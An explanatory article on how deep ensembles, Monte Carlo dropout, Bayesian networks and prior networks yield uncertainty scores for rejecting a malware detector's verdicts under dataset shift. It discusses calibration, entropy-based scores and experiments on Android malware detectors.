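# Uncertainty from ensembles and Bayesian networks as a reason to reject a malware detector's verdict

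## Why would a malware detector decline to give a verdict?

Malware is software written to do harm on other people's devices, for instance by stealing data or locking files until the owner pays. A malware detector labels files as malicious or benign. Many detectors learn to do this from large collections of labelled files. This lets them recognise new variants of old programs, but malware changes quickly, and a detector may be less reliable on files unlike those it was trained on. One safeguard is to have the detector also score how doubtful each verdict is. Files with doubtful verdicts go to an analyst or a slower test, and the rest get an automatic answer.

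A missed malicious file can open a whole network to attack, while false alarms interrupt people's work and take up security staff's time. Benign files on a network tend to outnumber malicious ones by 80 to 1, according to Nguyen, Raff and colleagues (2021) in *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints*. At that ratio, a detector that wrongly flags 1 percent of benign files raises 80 false alarms for every 100 malicious files.

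### From a file to a verdict

Most research detectors use static analysis, which inspects a file without running it. They first turn the file into a list of numbers, called features. An Android app is a zip archive whose contents include a manifest of the permissions the app requests and a file of executable code. Drebin, a widely studied Android detector, checks the app against a list of more than two million permissions, system calls and other items, and records 1 for each item it finds and 0 for each it does not. *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) kept only the 10,000 items that carried the most weight, and performance stayed about the same. For Windows programs, *Enhancing Decision-Making in Windows PE Malware Classification During Dataset Shifts* (Yumlembam, Issac and Jacob, 2025) used a common scheme that yields 2,381 numbers per file, covering header fields, imported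 functions, text strings and the frequency of each byte value.

The second step turns the features into a single number. Drebin multiplies each feature by a learned weight and adds up the products. A neural network does something similar in several layers. A detector's last layer usually passes the resulting total $a$ through the sigmoid function, $p = 1/(1+e^{-a})$, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives 0.5, a total of 5 gives 0.993, and a total of −5 gives 0.007. In *Can We Leverage Predictive Uncertainty to Detect Dataset Shift and Adversarial Examples*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2021) treat $p$ as the probability that the file is malicious. Their detectors label a file malicious if $p$ is at least 0.5 and benign otherwise.

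This procedure always ends in a verdict, because every list of numbers produces a total, and every total gives a $p$ that falls on one side of the threshold. Even an app that contains none of the 10,000 listed items gets a verdict, computed from a row of zeros. An unfamiliar file doesn't necessarily get a $p$ near 0.5, because the total reflects how the features add up, not how close the file is to the training files. An app from an unfamiliar family can get a $p$ of 0.01 because it shares a few items with benign apps. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, describe it as a general drawback of learned models that they return a prediction even for an input very different from the training data.

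### How files come to differ from the training files

*Dataset shift* is any difference between the distribution of the files a detector was trained on and that of the files it is used on. Li and colleagues distinguish three forms: files from another source, files from a later period, and files altered by an attacker.

A difference in source can be easy to overlook. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) describes an experiment with two collections of Android apps. Both contained the same 10,000 benign apps from Google Play, but the 1,000 malicious apps in the first collection came from Chinese app markets, while those in the second came from Google Play. A classifier with Drebin's features detected 96.4 percent of the malware in the first collection and 84.6 percent in the second. One of its five strongest signs of a benign app was the address "play.google.com",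 so the classifier had partly learned which store an app came from. A detector trained on the first collection would presumably do badly on malicious apps from Google Play, even though its test results would have looked excellent.

*Drift* is dataset shift that arises as malware and legitimate software change over time, without an attacker targeting the detector. Kan and colleagues measured its effect on detectors using 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, about 10 percent of them malicious. They scored detectors by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are right) and recall (the share of malware caught). Drebin's F1 was 0.85 when they mixed apps from all the years and split them at random, but 0.47 when they trained it on apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from 2015 to 2018. A random split is likely to put at least one member of every malware family into the training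 set, whereas in real use new families appear after training.

How much a detector's performance drops on later files depends on the dataset as well as the time elapsed. In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) ran five detectors on two Android datasets covering the same years, and all five scored consistently higher on one of them. New malware families steadily replaced older ones in the harder dataset, while the easier one showed no clear trend. The datasets also differ in their app markets and in how many antivirus engines had to flag an app before it counted as malware. A test on later files may therefore also involve a change in source.

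An *evasion sample* is malware that someone has altered so that it still works but a detector calls it benign. In an example from Yumlembam and colleagues, an attacker disguises a ransomware program's code with techniques absent from the training data. The detector rates the program 55 percent benign and 45 percent malicious, and lets it through. The Google Play experiment suggests that an attacker could also use a cruder trick, pasting "play.google.com" into a malicious app to push the total towards benign without changing what the app does.

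Packing compresses or scrambles a program so that its contents are hard to inspect. Many malware writers use it to avoid detection. Legitimate companies also use it to protect their code, so a packed file is unusual but not necessarily malicious.

Whatever form the shift takes, the errors it causes go unnoticed at first. A company could in principle track the detector's error rate and retrain when it rises, but this requires the true labels, which *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) notes typically arrive after a significant delay. Until then, the company has only the detector's own scores to go on.

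### Rejecting a verdict

*Rejection* means withholding the automatic verdict on a file and sending the file for further examination. The idea goes back at least to 1970. An analyst might then take the program apart, or software might run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no harm. The system can also quarantine the file until someone has checked it. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, note that commercial scanners already quarantine files whose risk exceeds a preset threshold. The rejection rule is usually added to a finished detector and compares a score with a cut-off. *DRMD* (2025) instead trains the detector with rejection as an extra possible action.

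The *acceptance rate*, which many papers call coverage, is the share of files for which the rejection rule keeps the detector's verdict. An *accepted error* is a wrong verdict that the rule keeps. Suppose a detector judges 1,000 files and gets 50 wrong, an error rate of 5 percent. A rule then rejects 100 of the verdicts, 30 of which were wrong.

| | Right verdict | Wrong verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
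| Accepted | 880 | 20 | 900 |
| Rejected | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

The acceptance rate is 90 percent. Of the 900 accepted verdicts, 20 are wrong, so the error rate falls from 5 percent to 2.2 percent. The system also discards 70 correct verdicts, which somebody has to work out again. Rejecting 100 files at random would catch 5 of the 50 errors on average and leave the error rate at 5 percent. The rule in the example therefore does better than random rejection, though it requires more than three files to be examined for every error it catches. A stricter cut-off would catch more errors and discard more correct verdicts. Analysts can examine only a small fraction of new files, which limits how strict the cut-off can be.

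A lower error rate does not always mean better detection. Suppose a detector checks 1,000 files, 100 of them malicious, and makes 50 errors by missing 20 malicious files and raising 30 false alarms. It catches 80 malicious files, for an F1 of 0.76. If it then rejects 100 verdicts, including 10 of the misses, 20 of the false alarms and 60 of the correct detections, the error rate falls from 5 percent to 2.2 percent. But only 20 correct detections remain, and F1 on the accepted files falls to 0.67. Herzog and colleagues compared sixteen combinations of detector and confidence score on Android apps from July 2022 to December 2024, and in nine of them rejection lowered F1 on the remaining apps. An analyst may still catch the rejected malware later, but F1 on the accepted files does not count that.

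### What the probability is worth

The obvious score for a rejection rule is the detector's own probability: accept the verdict when $p$ is close to 0 or 1, and reject it when $p$ is close to 0.5. This would be a sound rule if the probabilities meant what they appear to mean. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Li and colleagues call a detector well calibrated if, among the files to which it gives probability $q$, a share $q$ is malicious:

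$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid p(z) = q) = q \quad \text{for every } q \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

Here $z$ is a file and $y = 1$ means that it is malicious. If a calibrated detector gives 200 files a probability of 0.9, about 180 should be malware. Calibration also means adjusting a detector's outputs towards this goal.

A detector can be accurate but badly calibrated. Suppose one scores every malicious file 0.51 and every benign file 0.49. With a threshold of 0.5 it makes no mistakes, but all of the files it scores 0.51 are malicious, when good calibration would mean that only 51 percent were. A rule that rejects verdicts with scores near 0.5 would reject all of this detector's verdicts, even though they are correct.

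A perfectly calibrated detector can still be useless for rejection. If 10 percent of the files in a collection are malicious, a detector that gives every file a score of 0.1 is perfectly calibrated, because the score matches the share of malicious files. But it calls every file benign and catches no malware. Since every file has the same score, no cut-off can separate the wrong verdicts from the right ones. Herzog and colleagues make the same objection to judging a rejection score by its calibration alone.

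A probability near 0.5 also does not distinguish between two kinds of doubt. *Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from noise or overlap in the data, and more data would not remove it. For example, an app that parents install to follow a child's phone and an app that a stalker hides on a victim's phone may request the same permissions and make the same system calls. If their features are identical, no amount of training will let the detector tell them apart. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from a lack of similar training data, and more data could reduce it. The first member of a new malware family is a typical case. Several networks might agree on all the training files and still disagree about this one, because the training data did not determine how to classify it.

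Most dataset shift should raise epistemic uncertainty, which an ordinary detector is poorly equipped to express. Hendrickx and colleagues explain that most standard classifiers learn how the label depends on the features, but not how common a given set of features is. Their probabilities can therefore flag files in a region where the classes overlap, but are not designed to flag files far from anything in the training set. Ensembles, dropout and Bayesian networks are meant to flag those files too, by comparing the predictions of several networks or of several versions of one network.

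### What a rejection signal has to do

A useful uncertainty score must be higher on wrong verdicts than on right ones. In the example with 1,000 files, the rule rejected 60 percent of the wrong verdicts (30 of 50) and only about 7 percent of the right ones (70 of 950). A common measure is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong verdict has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. This measure depends only on the order of the scores, so a score can do well on it without being a calibrated probability. If uncertainty rises equally on all unfamiliar files, including those the detector gets right, rejection will mostly create work.

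The other requirement is that a threshold set on past data must still work after the shift. Nguyen and colleagues criticise earlier malware studies for choosing the threshold between benign and malicious on the same test files they used to report results, which nobody can do in practice. In their experiments, this could misstate the share of malware caught by more than 30 percent in relative terms. The same caution applies to a rejection threshold. Herzog and colleagues reset theirs every month so that it would have rejected 400 apps a month over the previous six months, or 11.7 percent of arriving apps on average. The threshold actually rejected between 8.9 and 23.6 percent, depending on the detector and the score.

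Analysts can notice when a threshold rejects twice as many files as planned, because their queue grows. But confident mistakes on a new malware family don't lengthen the queue, so the team may not learn of them until the true labels come in.

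## How do ensembles, dropout and Bayesian networks produce an uncertainty score?

Training a neural network fixes one value for each of its weights. Many other sets of weights would fit the training files about as well but give a different probability that a new file is malware. Deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and Bayesian neural networks all run a file through several plausible sets of weights and measure how much the resulting probabilities differ.

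### Averaging over plausible weights

Bayesian statistics has an exact rule for combining these predictions. Let $\theta$ be one complete set of weights and $D$ the training files with their labels. A *prior*, $p(\theta)$, expresses how plausible each set of weights is before training. Bayes' rule turns it into a *posterior*, which expresses how plausible the set is given the training data:

$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(D)}$$

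The prediction for a new file $x$ is the average over all sets of weights, with each set counted in proportion to its posterior:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\,p(\theta \mid D)\,d\theta$$

Suppose only three sets of weights were possible, with posterior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If their predicted probabilities that a file is malicious were 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the averaged probability would be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.71.

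*Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell et al., 2015) explains that the integral can't be solved exactly for a real network, because there are too many weights and the formula for the network's output does not allow it. A network that feeds the 2,381 features of a Windows file into 512 units has about 1.2 million weights in its first layer alone. Statisticians often estimate such integrals with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits each set of weights in proportion to its posterior probability. But Nguyen and colleagues note that common versions of this method need calculations over the entire training set, which is hard when malware collections run to terabytes.

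The practical methods therefore average over a small number $T$ of sets of weights:

$$p(y = 1 \mid x) \approx \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p(y = 1 \mid x, \theta_t)$$

They differ mainly in how they obtain $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_T$.

### Deep ensembles

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed training several copies of the same network, and recommended five. Each copy starts from different random weights and goes through the full training set in a different random order. Training lowers the error in small steps, and a network has many different solutions with low error, so copies that start from different weights tend to end up at different solutions. Every copy scores a new file, and the ensemble averages their probabilities.

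Older ensemble methods make their members differ by training each one on its own random sample of the training set, drawn with replacement. Such a sample contains only about 63 percent of the distinct examples, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that training on these samples made their networks worse. The members of a deep ensemble therefore all learn from the same files.

Disagreement among the members of a deep ensemble captures only the variation caused by random training, not the variation caused by which examples happened to end up in the training set. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, estimated both by training ensembles on randomly reweighted copies of a dataset. Random training usually accounted for more of the variation, which helps explain why deep ensembles work well in practice. However, reweighting a collection of apps from Google Play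 cannot show what a detector would have learned from apps in a Chinese market.

An ensemble of five networks needs five times the training, storage and per-file computation of a single network. Training the members in parallel takes less time but does not reduce the total computation, as *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) points out. The benefit of adding a member also shrinks as the ensemble grows. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured an error rate of 22.2 percent with one network, 19.1 percent with five and 18.7 percent with ten.

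### Monte Carlo dropout

Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, showed how to get varied predictions from a single network. During training, dropout switches off randomly chosen units for each example so that the network does not fit the training data too closely. Developers normally turn dropout off after training, but in Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on. The detector processes the same file $T$ times, with different random units switched off each time, and averages the $T$ probabilities.

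Suppose three units in the last layer contribute +2, +2 and −1 to a file's total. With all three on, the total is 3 and the probability of malware is 0.95. Switching off one of the +2 units lowers the total to 1 and the probability to 0.73. Switching off the −1 unit instead raises the total to 4 and the probability to 0.98. If there were a hundred units and all their contributions had the same sign, switching off a few would hardly change the probability.

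Gal and Ghahramani write the weights used in layer $i$ as

$$\mathbf{W}_i = \mathbf{M}_i \cdot \mathrm{diag}(\mathbf{z}_i)$$

where $\mathbf{M}_i$ holds the trained weights and $\mathbf{z}_i$ is a random list of zeros and ones. Each zero removes one unit's contribution. They proved that training with dropout before every layer of weights approximates Bayesian inference in a deep Gaussian process, a statistical model that assigns probabilities to whole functions. The random lists then act as draws from an approximate posterior.

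Lakshminarayanan and colleagues find this interpretation less convincing when developers fix the fraction of units to switch off in advance. They argue that a sensible approximation to the posterior has to depend on the training data, and a preset fraction does not. They find it more plausible to view the passes as an ensemble whose members share weights. The fraction matters because it affects how much the predictions vary. If it were zero, all $T$ passes would give the same answer, however unfamiliar the file.

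The method needs only one training run and also works with existing networks trained with dropout. It requires extra computation at test time. Nguyen and colleagues used 16 passes per file, switching off 10 percent of units, in a detector that reads a program's raw bytes.

### A distribution for every weight

A Bayesian neural network stores a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. In the version by Blundell and colleagues, called Bayes by Backprop, each distribution is a Gaussian, or bell curve, with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. Together these curves form a distribution $q(\theta)$ over sets of weights. Training adjusts the curves to bring $q$ as close as possible to the true posterior, an approach known as variational inference. It does so by minimising the cost

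$$\mathcal{F} = \mathrm{KL}\left[q(\theta) \,\|\, p(\theta)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log p(D \mid \theta)\right]$$

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $q$ is from the prior. The second term, including its minus sign, is large when weights drawn from $q$ predict the training labels badly. A weight's curve becomes narrow if the labels depend strongly on its exact value, and stays close to the prior if they hardly depend on it.

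Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, needs to know how the cost changes with each $\mu$ and $\sigma$. This is awkward when the weights are random draws. The *reparameterisation* method solves the problem by moving the randomness into a separate variable. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a number $\epsilon$ for every weight from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
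2. Compute the weight $w = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$, where $\sigma = \log(1 + e^{\rho})$. This formula keeps $\sigma$ positive whatever the value of $\rho$.
3. Run a batch of training files through the network with these weights and calculate the cost.
4. Adjust $\mu$ and $\rho$ in the direction that lowers the cost.

For example, if $\mu = 0.8$ and $\sigma = 0.3$, drawing $\epsilon = -1$ gives a weight $w$ of 0.5, and drawing $\epsilon = 2$ gives 1.4. Once $\epsilon$ is fixed, $w$ depends smoothly on $\mu$ and $\sigma$, so the usual gradient calculation works. To classify a new file, the detector draws $T$ sets of weights, runs the file through the network with each set and averages the results.

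This takes a single training run, but the network stores two numbers per weight instead of one and, according to Gal and Ghahramani, takes longer to train.

The uncertainty also depends on the choice of prior. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), for instance, describes a version of Bayes by Backprop whose prior combines two Gaussians with default standard deviations of 0.1 and 1.5. The choice matters most for features the training data contains no information about. Suppose the feature list includes a permission that no training app requests. Its value is 0 in every training file, so its weights never affect a training prediction and stay close to the prior. When an app finally requests the permission, the predictions vary a lot under a wide prior but little under a narrow one. In a deep ensemble trained with weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, these weights shrink towards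 zero in every member, so all the members largely ignore the permission.

Independent Gaussians describe only variations around one solution, while the members of a deep ensemble can reach quite different solutions. Nguyen and colleagues cite this as the reason ensembles give competitive uncertainty estimates without explicit Bayesian inference.

### From several predictions to one score

Each of these methods produces $T$ probabilities, $p_1, \dots, p_T$, with an average of $\bar{p}$. The usual scores are based on entropy, which measures how uncertain a yes-or-no outcome is:

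$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit. Entropy is 1 bit at $p = 0.5$ and falls to 0 as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. There are three related scores:

- *Predictive entropy*, $H(\bar{p})$, is the entropy of the averaged probability and measures total uncertainty.
- *Expected entropy*, $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(p_t)$, is the average of the members' own entropies and serves as an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty.
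- *Mutual information*, $H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(p_t)$, is the difference between the two. It measures how much the members disagree and serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

*Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017) introduced this split for Bayesian networks, and researchers now apply it to ensembles and dropout as well. The table shows the scores for four files from an ensemble of five models.

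| Members' probabilities of malware | Average | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

When every ensemble member outputs 0.5, they all rate the app as equally likely to be malware or benign, given its features. This could happen with the phone-tracking apps that both parents and stalkers use. When the outputs are split evenly between 0.99 and 0.01, the average is still 0.5, but the individual predictions are confident and contradictory. With five members, changing one output from 0.99 to 0.01 while the others stay at 0.99 raises mutual information from 0 to 0.65.

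When all five members output 0.01, predictive entropy and mutual information are both close to zero. The scores are the same whether the file is a harmless calculator or new malware that all five members mistake for a harmless program. Mutual information can't flag the mistake when predictive entropy is this low, because it never exceeds predictive entropy.

*Uncertainty in Gradient Boosting via Ensembles* (Malinin, Prokhorenkova and Ustimenko, 2020) compared predictive entropy and mutual information on eight classification datasets. It used ensembles of ten boosted-tree models, each of which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. On all eight datasets, predictive entropy was better at finding wrong predictions, while mutual information was better at telling normal test data from data taken from an unrelated dataset. On a dataset of census records, mutual information gave a randomly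 chosen outside example a higher score than a normal one 89 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for predictive entropy. A new malware family is probably harder to spot than data from an unrelated dataset, because it consists of the same kind of files as the training set.

Predictive entropy is worst at detecting unfamiliar inputs when familiar ones are hard to classify. Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, trained a network with dropout on handwritten digits and tested whether its uncertainty was higher on characters from other alphabets. Predictive entropy was higher for the unfamiliar character than for the digit 98.8 percent of the time. They then added heavy noise to all the images, in both training and testing, which made the digits hard to read. The figure fell to 58.4 percent for predictive entropy and from 99.3 to 79.1 percent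 for mutual information.

### Prior networks

Malinin and Gales proposed training a single network to output the spread that an ensemble's predictions would have shown. For each file, their *prior network* outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible probabilities. A malware detector needs two parameters, $\alpha_1$ for malicious and $\alpha_0$ for benign. The predicted probability of malware is $\alpha_1/(\alpha_1 + \alpha_0)$, and the distribution clusters more tightly around that value as the sum of the parameters grows.

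If both parameters are 50, the network predicts 0.5 and values far from 0.5 are unlikely, as when five ensemble members all output 0.5. Mutual information is then about 0.007 bits. If both are 1, the network still predicts 0.5, but every probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and mutual information is about 0.28 bits. The detector computes these scores in a single pass.

The predicted probability depends only on the ratio between the parameters, so ordinary training doesn't determine their sum. Malinin and Gales therefore trained the network on both normal and unfamiliar data. The target output was a distribution tightly concentrated on the correct class for normal data and a completely flat one for unfamiliar data.

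Unfamiliar data is hard to find because a developer can't collect samples of malware families that don't exist yet. Malinin and Gales suggest generating artificial examples at the edge of the training data or using examples from another dataset. Both kinds may not resemble future malware, and Yumlembam and colleagues suspect that depending on such examples limited the prior network they tested on Windows programs. *Prior and Posterior Networks* (2021), a survey of related methods, lists several that don't need unfamiliar examples in training.

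### What the methods cost

| Method | Training runs | Passes per file | Stored parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1 | 1 | 1× |
| Deep ensemble of $T$ networks | $T$ | $T$ | $T$× |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 | $T$ | 1× |
| Variational Bayesian network | 1, but slower | $T$ | 2× |
| Prior network | 1, with unfamiliar examples | 1 | about 1× |

The number of passes matters because detectors scan so many files. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2014 estimate that most antivirus vendors were seeing at least two million new malicious files a month. Sixteen passes per file would mean at least 32 million passes a month for those files alone. If the detector extracts features separately, however, it does so only once per file, so the total computation per scan rises less than sixteenfold.

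Some researchers have tried to reduce the computing resources ensembles need by having members share most of their layers and differ only near the output. *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* (2026) explains that such members can differ in how much they rely on a feature, but not in which features they learn. If the shared layers don't capture what is new about a file, no member will. *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) reports reducing this problem by adding a training penalty on similar members, which brought diversity close to that of a full ensemble while using about the same computing resources as one network.

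Boosted trees allow a different shortcut. A boosted model adds its trees one after another, so partly built versions of a single model can serve as the members of a "virtual" ensemble. Malinin and colleagues found that this took a tenth of the computation of a real ensemble of ten, but the members were strongly correlated. On one marketing dataset, the virtual ensemble gave outside data a higher uncertainty score than normal data 78 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for the real one.

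### Why members should disagree on unfamiliar files

Training penalises every member of an ensemble for getting the training files wrong, so the members end up giving similar answers on those files and others like them. Training doesn't directly constrain their answers on files unlike the training data, so the random differences between members should show up most there.

Malinin and colleagues demonstrated this with an artificial dataset. It had two features with nine possible values each, for 81 combinations. They left out a heart-shaped group of combinations and trained ten boosted-tree models on 1,000 examples of each remaining combination. The models' disagreement perfectly identified the combinations left out.

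The result was less clear on a second artificial dataset, which had continuous features. Disagreement was high outside the training data, but it also rose along the boundaries between classes, probably because each model placed them slightly differently. A detector could therefore show some disagreement about a familiar kind of file that lies near the boundary between malicious and benign.

These examples had only two features. Malinin and Gales caution that in networks with tens of millions of weights, it is hard to guarantee that disagreement grows with distance from the training data.

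### Why members may agree anyway

Many neural networks use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into regions and computes a linear function within each. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this makes the network extremely confident about almost any input if the input is multiplied by a large enough number.

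To see why, multiply an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$. Beyond a certain point the scaled input stays within one region, where the total has the form

$$a(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v \cdot x) + b$$

with fixed $v$ and $b$. If $v \cdot x = 0.5$ and $b = 0$, the total is 5 at $\alpha = 10$ and 10 at $\alpha = 20$, and the probability of malware rises from 0.993 to 0.99995. It keeps approaching 1 as $\alpha$ grows, even though the input looks less and less like the training data. Temperature scaling, which divides the total by a constant, does not prevent this.

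The theorem concerns a single network, so it doesn't rule out a useful ensemble. If $v \cdot x$ is positive in some members and negative in others, they become confident in opposite verdicts and mutual information is high. If the sign is the same in all members, they converge on the same verdict and mutual information falls towards zero.

The proof also assumes that inputs can grow without limit. Hein and colleagues note that it doesn't directly apply to images, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. The same goes for Android features that are either 0 or 1. The sizes and counts in Windows features have no such limit unless the developer imposes one. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proposes fixing the overconfidence by adding an output class whose score exceeds the others far from the training data.

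Decision trees behave differently outside the range of the training data, but the result can be just as misleading. A tree sorts files with questions such as "Is the file larger than 5 megabytes?" and learns the cut-offs from the training files. If the largest training file is 40 megabytes, no cut-off lies above that size, so a 4-gigabyte file gets the same answer as a 40-megabyte file with otherwise identical features. Malinin and colleagues explain that tree models extend their predictions at the edge of the training data to everything beyond it. If the members of an ensemble agree about the 40-megabyte file, they will also agree about the 4-gigabyte one.

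Members also share their features and training files. If a new malware family differs from benign apps only in a system call that isn't on the detector's feature list, no member can distinguish its apps from benign ones, and adding more members won't help. Members can also learn the same misleading clue from their shared training files. If they all learn to treat "play.google.com" as a sign of a benign app, they could all label a malicious app from Google Play as benign.

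With some architectures, ensemble members disagree little even when they start from different random weights. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) studied networks that take graphs as input, as some malware detectors do when they represent a program by the connections between its functions. The members learned very similar mappings from input to output. In classification tasks, mutual information rarely exceeded a tenth of the maximum possible entropy. The members still agreed on data that differed from the training distribution, even as their errors grew.

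None of the sampling methods directly compares a new file with the training files, so an unfamiliar file can get a low uncertainty score if it resembles a familiar class. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues saw this when they trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on letters. Predictive entropy on the letters was generally higher with a deep ensemble than with Monte Carlo dropout, which was highly confident about some of them. But even the ensemble's members agreed strongly about the letter "I", because it looks like a 1.

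## Does uncertainty rise on Android apps from another source or a later year?

The members of an ensemble can agree about an unfamiliar app and all be wrong, and only experiments can show how often this happens. *LUNA* (Backes and Nauman, 2017) used Bayesian machine learning to quantify uncertainty in Android malware analysis. *Towards Improving the Trustworthiness of Hardware based Malware Detector* (2021) instead used an ensemble to detect malware from hardware measurements, because a Bayesian model would have been harder to build and slower to run. Li and colleagues then compared both approaches and Monte Carlo dropout on apps from another source and from later years.

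### Four networks, six methods

Li and colleagues built 24 detectors by combining four neural networks with six ways of producing a probability. The networks look at different parts of an app:

- *DeepDrebin* uses Drebin's list of features, each recorded as present or absent.
- *MultimodalNN* counts five kinds of features, including permissions, text strings and machine instructions. It processes each kind separately before combining them.
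- *DeepDroid* reads the app's instructions in order.
- *Droidetec* reads the sequence of functions that the app calls.

The six methods were a plain network, Monte Carlo dropout, a variational Bayesian network, a deep ensemble, a weighted ensemble, and temperature scaling. The weighted ensemble gives some members more weight than others, and temperature scaling adjusts a trained network's probabilities without changing its verdicts. Each ensemble had ten members, and the dropout and Bayesian versions made ten predictions per app. In Droidetec, only the last layer of the Bayesian version had distributions over its weights, because earlier research had found the method ineffective in networks of that type.

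For the first experiment, Li and colleagues used the Drebin collection, which has 5,560 malicious and 42,333 benign apps. They trained the detectors on 60 percent of the apps, used 20 percent to choose the best version of each network and tested on the remaining 20 percent. An app counted as malicious if at least four antivirus scanners flagged it, and as benign if none did.

On the held-out Drebin apps, all 24 detectors were at least 98 percent accurate. The uncertainty methods made little difference to DeepDrebin's accuracy, which was 99.28 percent for the plain network, 99.37 percent for the ensemble and 98.88 percent for the Bayesian version. However, the Bayesian version wrongly flagged 0.83 percent of benign apps, nearly three times the plain network's 0.31 percent.

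### Apps from another source

Li and colleagues then tested the same detectors on apps that VirusShare, a repository of suspected malware, had collected in 2013. The Drebin apps all dated from before that year, so the two sets differed in source and, to some extent, in time.

The VirusShare test set contained 12,383 malicious apps and only 340 benign ones. A detector that called every app malicious would have had an accuracy of 97.3 percent, higher than any of the 24 detectors. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging a detector's accuracy on malicious apps and its accuracy on benign apps. The detector that calls every app malicious would score 100 percent on the malicious apps and 0 percent on the benign ones, so its balanced accuracy would be 50 percent.

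The table shows the results for DeepDrebin. The last two columns are calculated from the two kinds of accuracy and the number of apps in each class.

| DeepDrebin version | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Malware caught | Benign apps recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 63.96% | 77.59% | about 63% | about 92% |
| Deep ensemble | 61.76% | 78.04% | about 61% | about 95% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 74.39% | 83.53% | about 74% | about 93% |
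| Variational Bayesian | 82.69% | 87.07% | about 82% | about 92% |

The plain network missed more than a third of the malware, compared with only 3.9 percent on the held-out Drebin apps. The ensemble missed nearly 300 more malicious apps than the plain network, but its balanced accuracy was higher because it recognised about ten more benign apps. The test set has so few benign apps that each one affects balanced accuracy as much as 36 malicious apps. Balanced accuracy is fairer than ordinary accuracy here, but small differences in it may be due to a few apps.

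These figures cover all the apps, before any rejection, so they show that the Bayesian version of DeepDrebin classified the VirusShare apps better, not that its uncertainty scores were better. Li and colleagues suggest that the Bayesian method helped partly through regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. A regularised network may rely less on clues that only work for one collection. The ensemble's members all learned from the same Drebin apps, so they could all rely on the same clues of this kind.

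The Brier score, where lower is better, gives some idea of how confident the mistakes were. It is the average of $(p - y)^2$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of malware and $y$ is 1 for a malicious app and 0 for a benign one. A confident mistake scores nearly 1, while a probability of 0.5 always scores 0.25. On VirusShare, DeepDrebin scored 0.35 as a plain network and 0.32 as an ensemble, both worse than predicting 0.5 for every app. Dropout scored 0.20 and the Bayesian version 0.13. The plain network got 36 percent of the apps wrong, so a Brier score of 0.35 suggests that it was close to certain about most of its mistakes.

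The best method varied by detector. For MultimodalNN, the ensemble raised accuracy from 69.0 to 72.7 percent, while the Bayesian version lowered it to 58.2 percent. For DeepDroid, dropout did best, raising accuracy from 52.9 to 65.5 percent. Li and colleagues note that a Bayesian network needs a suitable prior, which makes it hard to get good results with every kind of detector. They report one figure for each version, not a range over several training runs, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

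DeepDroid and Droidetec also truncate large apps to save memory. DeepDroid reads at most the first 700,000 instructions, and Droidetec at most the first 100,000 function calls. Li and colleagues think this contributed to their poor results on VirusShare. If the malicious code comes after the cutoff, it isn't in any ensemble member's input, so it can't make the members' predictions differ.

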